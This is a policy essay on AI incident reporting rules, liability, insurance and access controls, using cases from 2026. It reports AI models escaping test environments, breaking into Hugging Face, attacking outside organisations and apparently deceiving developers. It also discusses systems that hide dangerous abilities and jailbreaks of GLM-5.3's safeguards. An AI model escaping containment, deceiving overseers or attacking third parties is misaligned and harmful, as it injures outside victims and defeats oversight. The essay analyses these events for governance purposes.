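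Enforcement is weak in both states. Every developer above the compute threshold must report incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in revenue can be fined for not doing so. For the smallest of these, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) puts the EU's maximum fine at 3% of turnover or more. Neither state law lets the office that receives the reports stop a company from using a model, whereas the European Commission can demand access to models and order recalls. New York's law also lost its outside audit requirement and whistleblower protections during negotiations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

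There is no official count of the reports filed in California in 2026, because the state's first yearly summary isn't due until 2027. The public evidence consists of a few individual cases.

### What the duties caught in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an environment for testing their cybersecurity skills and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The models got in through a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

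OpenAI saw models leaving their test environment in late May and let the test continue, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs.

The rules did not clearly require OpenAI to tell anyone in May. The code calls for data on near misses only as background in a report on an actual serious incident, and SB 53 doesn't mention near misses. The duties therefore did not cover the events that officials could have learned from in time.

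SB 53 probably didn't require a report in July either, because the breach apparently didn't kill or injure anyone. California could argue that the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, but it would also have to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's law would have had the same gap if it had already been in force.

OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the breach, but lawyers and commentators disagree about whether it had to. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that OpenAI was required to report it, but that future incidents may fall outside the duty. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, is less sure that the duty applied.

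The dispute is about how far the AI Act's exemption for research extends. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the breach mainly to a research model used only internally. Some lawyers argue that the exemption puts testing outside the Act's reach, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). But people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The code supports reading the Act broadly, since companies that sign it agree to report incidents throughout a model's life cycle, but it can't override the Act's own definitions.

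Sceptics and believers in superintelligence both have reason to want incident reporting to cover unreleased models. Sceptics can support it because a break-in harms the victim just as much when the model responsible is not yet on sale. Believers expect the most dangerous systems to exist inside companies before anyone releases them. Legislators could require a report whenever a model enters another organisation's systems without permission, even during research, and still exempt experiments that affect nobody else. This would go further than the California report, which recommends incident reporting as a way to monitor AI after release.

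Uncertainty about the rules may already affect what companies report. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not formally reported another security incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the law doesn't make clear how serious an incident has to be before companies must report it.

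The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and had sent both companies formal requests for information by mid-October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the cases as the first test of the rules. Bloomberg reported in early December that formal investigations could open that month or in January, but a spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. By then about five months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure, a delay that would worry a believer in superintelligence who expects AI to advance quickly.

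The Hugging Face case also shows why companies should have to update their reports. OpenAI first saw the breach mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. If it had filed only one report, in July, the authorities might have recorded the breach as an ordinary hack and missed the evidence about loss of control.

### What a year of reports could show

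Reports could also help settle the dispute over forecasts, if the two sides say in advance what they expect. Suppose that the believers' theory predicts ten serious loss-of-control incidents a year and the sceptics' theory predicts two. If incidents happen independently of one another, a standard formula for rare events (the Poisson distribution) shows how far a given number of reports, n, should shift the odds. The odds in favour of the believers' theory are multiplied by

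(10/2)^n × e^(−(10 − 2)).

If companies report eight incidents, the odds that the believers' theory is correct rise about 131-fold. A sceptic who gave the theory a 0.1% chance should now give it about 12%, and a believer who gave it 25% should now give it about 98%. If companies report only two incidents, the believer's estimate should instead fall to about 0.3%. Five reports would barely change either estimate.

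The method works only if both sides fix their predictions beforehand. A sceptic who saw eight reports and then decided that the sceptics' theory had predicted eight would multiply the odds by about 0.8 and hardly change position. Both sides also have to agree on how to count. Claude's attacks on three organisations could count as one incident or three, and that choice changes the odds 25-fold because each extra report multiplies them by five. The predictions should also depend on how much companies use and test AI. If use and testing doubled, both theories would predict twice as many incidents, and eight reports would favour the sceptics' theory by about 23 to one.

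Under-reporting can reverse the result. The table assumes that both sides know what share of incidents companies report.

| Reports in the year | Share of incidents reported | Sceptic, starting at 0.1% | Believer, starting at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | All | 12% | 98% |
| 2 | All | 0.0008% | 0.3% |
| 2 | Half | 0.05% | 13% |
| 2 | One in five | 0.5% | 63% |

If companies report one incident in five, two reports suggest about ten incidents, as the believers' theory predicted. Two reports count against that theory only if companies report more than about 40% of incidents. Under SB 53's definition, the count would be nearly meaningless because it would rarely include escapes that injure nobody.

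Even a reliable count of incidents might not settle whether superintelligence is achievable, because a sceptic could accept that AI systems often escape control and still think superintelligence is impossible.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could help estimate how much companies leave out of their own reports. Anthropic's "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026) announced that six METR staff had received access similar to employees', and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

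OpenAI's "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

If evaluators found ten incidents on their own and the company had already reported four of them, they would estimate that the company reports about 40% of its incidents. This estimate would probably be too high, because both are more likely to notice obvious incidents than hidden ones. Evaluators can also investigate a known incident, as METR did after the Hugging Face breach, when it released a separate report alongside OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

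METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's AI progress was speeding up. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026" (November 2026), saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore can't check much of METR's reasoning. Companies could give such material to the offices that receive incident reports, since California and New York already keep those reports confidential.

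Unlike bank examiners, these evaluators have no legal powers. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to give any evaluator access. Members of the public can report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, so an evaluator could too, unless a confidentiality agreement prevented it. But the law's protection against retaliation covers only employees. METR also works with both companies, so a flaw in its methods could affect what the public learns about each.

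### Under-reporting, burden and disasters without warning

Companies have reasons not to report incidents, since a report can bring bad publicity and an investigation, and may later help someone suing the company. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents and may now face formal proceedings, while a company that hid a similar escape might face none. According to act legal, the Commission has made clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Companies will probably judge that assurance by how the Commission treats OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission could punish poor containment and still encourage disclosure if it punished hiding an incident much more severely.

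Sceptics mainly object to the burden of reporting, which is a no-regrets measure only if the burden is smaller than the harm it prevents. The current state rules affect few companies, but from January a single incident could require reports to California, New York and the EU on three different deadlines. Both states allow their officials to accept compliance with federal reporting rules instead, if those rules are about as strict or stricter, although New York would still want a copy of each report. The code also lets companies combine similar incidents and adjust the amount of detail to the severity.

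Requiring companies to report near misses as well would create more work, and too many trivial reports could bury the important ones. Legislators could limit the duty to near misses in which a model got past a control meant to contain it, which would have covered the escapes OpenAI saw in May. A report of a few lines would be enough at first, and officials could ask for more when several companies described the same problem.

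Some catastrophes might come without warning, because a system able to deceive its developers could behave well until it no longer needed their cooperation. Suppose the believer's 25% consists of 15% for the theory that predicts ten incidents a year and 10% for a second theory, in which dangerous systems hide and only two incidents are reported, as the sceptics also predict. After a year with two reports, the probability of the first theory drops to about 0.15%, but that of the second rises to nearly 12%, because two reports fit it as well as they fit the sceptics' theory. The believer would therefore be wrong to take the quiet year as proof of safety.

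Mengesha adds that learning from failures becomes less practical as the possible harm grows and the time to respond shrinks. People who think superintelligence is achievable therefore have reason to support reporting but not to rely on it. Reports about weaker systems can show which safeguards fail, but to find a system that hides its abilities, evaluators would have to look for signs of deception before it causes an incident.

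## Liability and insurance

Incident reporting helps officials learn about harm, while liability makes someone pay for it. Most liability rules belong to tort law, which lets people sue those who injure them or damage their property, even without a contract. The prospect of paying damages can also change what a company does before any harm occurs.

### How each rule changes a developer's choices

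Suppose a company is about to release an AI agent that makes payments for businesses. The agent has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs other people $1 billion, so the expected harm is $10 million. Another month of testing would cost the company $4 million and cut the chance to 0.2%, reducing the expected harm to $2 million. The testing is worth doing because it prevents $8 million of expected harm for $4 million. But a company that never had to pay for accidents would save $4 million by skipping the testing.

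Under a negligence rule, a company pays for an accident only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under a well-known standard that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a precaution is required when it costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. If safety tests meet that condition, a company that skips them is negligent. If it runs them and an accident happens anyway, the victims bear the loss.

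Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil explains that American law already applies this rule to uncommon activities that remain dangerous even when done carefully, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. He argues that the law should treat frontier AI development in much the same way.

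| Rule | Company's expected cost if it skips the tests | Expected cost if it runs them |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0 | $4 million |
| Negligence | $10 million | $4 million |
| Strict liability | $10 million | $6 million |

Both rules give the company a reason to test the agent, but they can lead to different decisions about whether to release it. Testing and the remaining accidents would cost $6 million. If the agent would earn $5 million before these costs, the company would release it under negligence but shelve it under strict liability. Shelving it is the better choice if those earnings reflect everything the agent is worth to society. If customers would gain much more than the company earns, strict liability would block a useful product.

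Negligence liability also encourages only precautions that a court can assess. A judge can find out whether a company ran a standard test, but will struggle to decide whether it should have trained the model differently. Strict liability gives the company a reason to look for safer training methods, because it pays for accidents whether or not it was negligent.

Product liability falls between negligence and strict liability. The victim must show that the product was defective, but not always that its maker was careless. American courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, so they consider many of the same questions as in a negligence case. This gives developers a reason to compare designs before release and record why they rejected the safer ones.

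### Whose forecast sets the level of care

Liability seems neutral between forecasts about superintelligence because developers pay damages only if harm occurs. A legislature can make them liable for loss of control without saying how likely it is. People who think superintelligence is impossible expect no such claims, while those who think it is close expect the threat of claims to make companies careful.

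The company still acts on its own estimate of the risk, however. Suppose it believes the payment agent's accidents are a tenth as likely as they really are. It expects to pay $1 million if it skips the tests and at least $4 million if it runs them, so it skips them under either rule. The companies most confident of safety therefore take the least care. They may also release first, since they see the least reason to wait.

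Negligence works slightly better than strict liability when a company is mildly overconfident. A company that estimates the risk at 45% of its true level expects to pay $4.5 million if it skips the tests. Under strict liability, it expects to pay about $4.9 million if it runs them, so it skips them. Under negligence, it expects to pay only $4 million if it runs them, because taking reasonable care removes all its liability. It therefore runs the tests. This advantage disappears if the court doesn't know what reasonable care would have been.

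Liability has the least effect on the developers that most underestimate the risk. A developer that doubts superintelligence is possible still has good reason to prevent ordinary accidents, for which there are records and perhaps past lawsuits, but it has no financial reason to prepare for a loss of control it considers impossible. A developer that believes in superintelligence may prepare just as little if it trusts its own methods of control too much.

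### Companies that could not pay for the harm

Even a company with an accurate forecast may take too little care if it could never pay for the damage. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell argued that people who cannot pay in full for the harm they cause have too little reason to be careful or buy insurance, and too much reason to take part in dangerous activities.

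A company worth $500 billion whose system caused $10 trillion of harm could pay for at most 5% of it before going bankrupt. A precaution that cut the chance of this catastrophe by one in 10,000 would prevent $1 billion of expected harm but save the company at most $50 million, so the company would refuse to spend $60 million on it. A start-up worth $50 million would spend no more than $5,000 on the same precaution.

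Even 5% may be too high, because a catastrophe could make the company worthless before anyone sued, and nobody could sue after extinction. Managers may have other reasons to avoid disaster, including their own survival, but liability adds little to those.

A company may be unable to pay for the damage its AI causes even if superintelligence is never achieved. If an ordinary AI failure in the power grid did $2 trillion of damage, the same company could pay at most a quarter of it. People who doubt that superintelligence is achievable but worry about critical infrastructure therefore have reason to want a remedy too.

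### Damages that stand in for a catastrophe

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. Weil therefore proposes charging companies for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Courts normally award punitive damages, on top of compensation, to punish outrageous conduct. Under Weil's proposal, courts would use them to charge a company for raising the risk of a catastrophe that did not happen. The proposal resembles a carbon tax because it puts a price on endangering others.

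Suppose that releasing a model carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $10 million. The release also carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a smaller accident that the company could pay for. To make the company face the full $10 million in advance, the court must add

(1/1,000,000 × $10 trillion) ÷ (1/1,000) = $10 billion

to the compensation for each smaller accident. The company then expects to pay one thousandth of $10 billion, which is $10 million.

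This partly solves the problem of overconfident developers. A company that considers the catastrophe impossible would still face $10 billion in damages if the smaller accident occurred. The company has to judge how likely that accident is, which it can do from tests and incident reports. The court judges how likely the catastrophe was.

But the size of the award then depends on the disputed forecast. If the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion, the expected loss is $10,000 and the extra award is only $10 million. Someone who considers the catastrophe impossible would add nothing. In the forecasting study described earlier, the initial estimates of the skeptics and concerned experts differed by a factor of 250, and so would awards based on them. Two juries could hear the same facts and set very different awards because they believed different expert witnesses.

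A legislature could reduce that unpredictability by writing an assumed probability into law and revising it at fixed intervals. Sceptics could then see in advance how much the assumption would cost. A probability of one in a million would cost $10 million per release, which a large company might tolerate, but one in a thousand would cost $10 billion.

The method also works only if smaller accidents are much more likely than the $10 trillion catastrophe. If the two were equally likely, the extra award for a smaller accident would have to be $10 trillion, which a company worth $500 billion could not pay. The smaller accident would have to be at least 20 times as likely as the catastrophe to bring the award down to $500 billion. Punitive damages would also fail if a system hid its dangerous behaviour until it could cause a catastrophe, because there would be no earlier case to bring.

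Critics also object that companies might learn to prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose two precautions each halve the chance of the smaller accident, but only the second also halves the chance of catastrophe. With a $10 billion award, each saves the company $5 million in expected punitive damages, so the company will choose the cheaper one, even if it doesn't reduce the risk of catastrophe. Smaller accidents, which serve as warnings, might then become rarer while the risk of catastrophe stays the same.

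Weil concedes this point in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, but replies that the formula should put heavy weight on elasticity, meaning how much the risk of catastrophe falls when a company works to prevent a particular kind of accident. A court would add a large extra award if an AI agent escaped its developer's controls, because better controls might also prevent a catastrophe, but it might add nothing if a medical chatbot gave the wrong dose. This improves the incentive, but the court must also estimate the elasticity, for which there is even less evidence than for the probability of catastrophe.

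American law would also have to change. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two gaps: victims usually have to prove negligence, and courts can seldom award punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that the Constitution would rarely permit punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. Even if Congress authorised them, punitive damages of $10 billion might therefore be hard to defend unless the accident had done more than $1 billion of damage.

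Other critics prefer regulation. The legal and policy scholars Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that tort law should mostly fill gaps until a regulator can take over. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people. A company that has to pay for those risks can look for precautions that no regulator has thought of. This argument is persuasive for ordinary accidents, but for a catastrophe someone must first put a price on the risk, and a court is no better placed to do that than an agency with technical staff.

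Weil says that most objections to the proposals come from people who doubt that AI poses a catastrophic risk or that the proposals could pass, and that few people who accept the risk object on the merits. That may be a fair defence of the design, but it also means that punitive damages of this kind appeal mainly to people who already accept the risk. Sceptics would have to accept much less to support strict liability for harm that has actually occurred.

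### Compulsory insurance

A government can also require developers to insure against the harm they might cause. An announcement for a talk by Weil (Harvard College, 2026) describes a framework that combines strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. Compulsory insurance makes more money available to pay claims. It also means that an insurer, rather than the developer, estimates the risk, and the insurer can inspect the company, charge more for bad practice or refuse cover.

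If a law requires $100 billion of cover, an insurer that puts the chance of a full claim at one in 1,000 each year needs to charge an annual premium of at least $100 million, before its costs and profit. One that puts the chance at one in 100,000 could charge $1 million. The developer will buy from the second, so competition can favour the most optimistic insurer just as it favours the most optimistic developer. A regulator could limit this by checking that insurers hold enough capital, or by making them share the risk in a pool.

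Insurance doesn't remove the judgment-proof problem. An insurer with a $100 billion limit loses the same amount in a $100 billion accident as in a $10 trillion catastrophe, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent the catastrophe. A $100 billion policy would also be very hard to buy.

Many insurers moved to limit their coverage of AI risks in 2025. In November the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. WR Berkley's proposed wording would have barred claims over any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for the American industry, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026.

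Other insurers saw a market for AI coverage. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies, backed by Lloyd's of London underwriters, that pay when an AI tool performs worse than promised. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combined insurance for AI agents with audits against a safety standard.

The exclusions are poor evidence that insurers expect superintelligence. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once. That could happen if thousands of businesses relied on the same faulty model, which is possible under the normal technology view.

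### Liability caps and public backstops

Nuclear power has faced a similar shortage of insurance. The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 and extended for 40 years in 2024, limits what American reactor operators must pay after an accident. The operator of a large reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If the damage is greater, operators across the country contribute up to roughly $160 million for each of their reactors, which raises the total to about $16 billion. Above that, the Act commits Congress to decide how to compensate the public, but sets aside no money.

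The shared layer gives every operator a financial reason to care how safely the others run their reactors. AI companies could do something similar. If six of them each promised $20 billion, they would have $120 billion for victims, far more than any one insurer is likely to offer but only 1.2% of a $10 trillion loss.

A liability cap would instead weaken developers' incentive to be careful. If liability were limited to $16 billion, the company worth $500 billion would pay at most 0.16% of a $10 trillion loss instead of 5%. The nuclear industry has a cap, but it is also closely supervised by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and can shut them down. An AI law that copied the cap without the supervision would give developers less reason to be careful than they have now.

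People who doubt superintelligence may see a public backstop as a subsidy for AI companies, while people who expect it may think the public will bear the cost of a catastrophe regardless of the law. How much a backstop adds to public costs depends largely on what a future Congress would pay without one, as RAND found with terrorism insurance. Governments could charge for a backstop as an insurer would, but they would have to work out how much to charge.

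### Pricing events that have never happened

Insurers normally base prices on past losses. *Dark Speculation* starts from the American terrorism insurance programme, whose 2024 questionnaire asked insurers to estimate their losses from an attack of a kind that had never occurred. It described a car bomb spreading 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta, and specified the wind. The estimates had to cover damaged property, interrupted business and workers' medical bills.

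The paper sorts possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those nobody has thought of. An estimate based on history alone counts only the first group. Writing scenarios moves some catastrophes from the third group into the second, where underwriters can price them. In the simplest version of the paper's model, accidents occur at random at a steady rate, and the expected annual loss is that rate multiplied by the average loss per accident.

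The calculation for an AI developer might look like this, with invented figures.

| Scenario | Chance per year | Loss | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update disrupts hospitals | 1 in 100 | $2 billion | $20 million |
| AI agents disable a regional power grid | 1 in 1,000 | $50 billion | $50 million |
| Loss of control causes a global catastrophe | 1 in 1 million | $10 trillion | $10 million |

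If none of these events had ever occurred, an estimate based only on past losses would be zero, while the scenarios give a total of $80 million. A sceptic could delete the last row and still accept a price of $70 million. A believer who put the chance of catastrophe at one in 10,000 would raise the last row to $1 billion, far more than the other two rows combined. The two could agree on insurance for the first two events and argue separately about who should bear the losses from the third.

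*Dark Speculation* recommends that the people who write the scenarios stay independent of those who price them. Otherwise, a team might overrate the probability of a story it had told well. The method can also reduce exaggerated fears, since an underwriter may find that a frightening story requires several unlikely steps, but the resulting estimates are still judgements. *Dark Speculation* notes that medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabularies and reporting systems needed to count drug injuries, and AI incident reports are only beginning to provide similar records.

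### The law in Europe

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A person harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that the company was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

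The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. Only individuals can claim, and not for property or data they use solely for work. Because Hugging Face is a company, it could not have used the directive to recover the cost of the break-in by OpenAI's models. National law may also let a developer escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. In a case about a loss of control, the two sides would then dispute whether scientists knew enough to foresee it.

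In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made suing over careless use of AI easier, partly by letting courts presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Each country's own law therefore still largely governs claims based on carelessness.

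### American lawsuits and bills

AI liability cases in American courts have mostly involved chatbots. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the host had not shown that the company was negligent. The same month, a federal judge in Florida let most of Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI and Google go ahead. Garcia's 14-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The judge allowed product liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

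In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle that case and several others on undisclosed terms. The families avoided a trial, but no court decided whether the product was defective. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had also died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that he had misused ChatGPT. These cases already give developers a reason to protect young users, whether or not superintelligence is achievable.

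The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would create a federal right to sue AI developers. A claimant could win by proving careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product or an unreasonably dangerous defect. For such a defect, the developer would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care". The bill would also stop developers from using contracts to waive victims' rights, and would let states adopt stronger protections.

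The bill partly addresses the judgment-proof problem. If a developer is insolvent or out of the court's reach, the victim could sue the deployer (the business or person using the system) for everything the developer would have owed. Deployers would then have a reason to avoid developers who couldn't pay for an accident. But this helps only if the deployer can pay, and it could make a small clinic liable for a large developer's mistake.

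The bill's definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not easily argue that a dangerous ability was unplanned. However, a claimant alleging a defective design would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Courts would also judge defects as they stood when the developer sold or distributed the system. That timing rule fits a chatbot better than an unreleased research model that breaks into another company's systems, even though the bill covers developers who build AI for their own use.

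Several proposals in autumn 2026 addressed such break-ins more directly. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would clarify when developers are liable for harm caused by their agents and make it easier for third parties to sue. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws. Victims could end up better or worse off under that draft, depending on which state protections they lost.

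Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis had taken a different approach in the RISE Act. The bill would shield developers from some lawsuits if they published information about how they trained their models and how the models should behave, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). Both sceptics and believers value such disclosure, but the shield would weaken developers' incentive to act on what they disclosed.

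Judging by Hashim and colleagues' account, the SAFE AI Act has the broadest liability provision of the three main frontier AI bills, a clause covering models' unintended actions against third parties. Rep. Sara Jacobs' office announced the bill's outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), which mentioned civil penalties, paid to the government for violating the rules, but not compensation for victims. The sponsors released the draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

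Such a clause would suit the Hugging Face case. Under ordinary negligence law, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI was careless, perhaps by pointing to the warning signs in May. If the final text makes developers liable without proof of fault, Hugging Face would only have to show that OpenAI's models broke in and caused a loss. Sceptics have reason to support that rule because it covers a break-in that has already happened and doesn't require a court to estimate the chance of catastrophe. For the same reason, it would do little to make a company prepare for a disaster larger than it could pay for.

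## Access controls and the case for resilience instead

Access controls limit who can obtain a dangerous capability, to prevent disasters whose damage no company could pay for. This approach is called nonproliferation, after the treaties that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The main alternative is resilience, which means preparing software, hospitals and power grids to withstand misuse of the capability, on the assumption that it will spread.

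### What each control restricts

Under staged release, a company gives a new model to vetted organisations before anyone else. Customer checks let it sell the model widely but restrict the riskiest functions to people whose identity and work it has verified. Weight security protects a model's learned parameters, or weights, from theft. A company can also withhold methods, announcing a dangerous discovery without explaining how to repeat it. Governments use export controls to deny foreign buyers the advanced chips that developers need to train and run large models.

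Synthetic DNA screening happens outside the AI industry. Companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, and check who is buying.

| Control | Cost if sceptics are right | What it protects if believers are right |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Ordinary customers and many defenders wait for a useful product | Time to fix weaknesses before attackers have the model |
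| Customer checks | Paperwork, less privacy and some refusals of legitimate users | The most dangerous functions stay away from anonymous users |
| Weight security | Money, and slower work inside the company | Thieves cannot run the model without its safeguards |
| Withholding methods | Outsiders cannot check the discovery or build on it | Attackers have to find the method themselves |
| Chip export controls | Lost sales and friction with other countries | Foreign developers progress more slowly and run fewer copies |
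| DNA order screening | Small costs and delays for laboratories | A barrier to biological attack, even if AI designed the weapon |

The costs in the table depend on how far each control goes. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes five levels of security, from stopping amateurs to withstanding the most determined operations by the most capable states. A sceptic has reason to pay for enough security to stop criminals. The highest level is much more expensive, and the best reason to pay for it is a belief that a stolen model could change the balance of power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that the company fixed that many issues in its internal systems. That suggests a serious effort, but doesn't show which attackers Anthropic could now keep out.

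### How much time a delay buys

Most of these controls only delay the spread of a capability, because other developers eventually catch up. The value of a delay is roughly its length in months multiplied by the number of weaknesses defenders fix each month. Defenders who fix 500 weaknesses a month would fix 1,000 during a two-month delay, more than the 600 they would fix during a six-month delay at 100 a month.

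The best test so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into software, and kept it off general sale. Anthropic first gave the model to about 50 organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could look for flaws in their own code (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, calls this approach differential access in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* and urges governments to treat the model's abilities as a national security risk.

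Sceptics suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, assessed the public evidence on how well the model finds flaws and how well it writes exploits, which are code that takes advantage of flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. A British government evaluation, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks.

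The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also included up to $100 million of free use, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending. Anthropic's delay therefore mainly kept better exploit writing away from attackers, who could already use other models to find flaws.

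Being seven months ahead of a trend doesn't guarantee a seven-month lead over rivals, since they can also beat the trend. Anthropic ended the most restrictive stage after nine weeks. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The company now controlled what most customers could do with the model instead of who could have it. In October it merged Glasswing with its programme for verifying security professionals and created three levels of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. OpenAI similarly limited the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first, Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

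Such safeguards matter less once a comparable model is available without them. In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but delayed publishing the weights on safety grounds. A researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) thought no Chinese developer had publicly done this before. Z.ai had released the weights by mid-September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that it took about five months for another model to arrive with strong exploit-writing abilities like those of Mythos Preview. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but did not work on Claude models with safeguards.

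Fasano and colleagues published this analysis for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so other estimates are useful. Barry uses Epoch AI's index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and finds that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. That was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, but it was still behind the leading models. Withholding a model like Mythos Preview therefore seems to delay wide access to comparable capabilities by five to seven months.

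### Whether defenders used the delay

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it finds in open-source software. On 2 November it listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, the people, often volunteers, who look after the code. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) takes these figures from Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026), Garrity adds that Anthropic's total had grown by almost 12,000 findings since early September, while fixes had risen by only 15.

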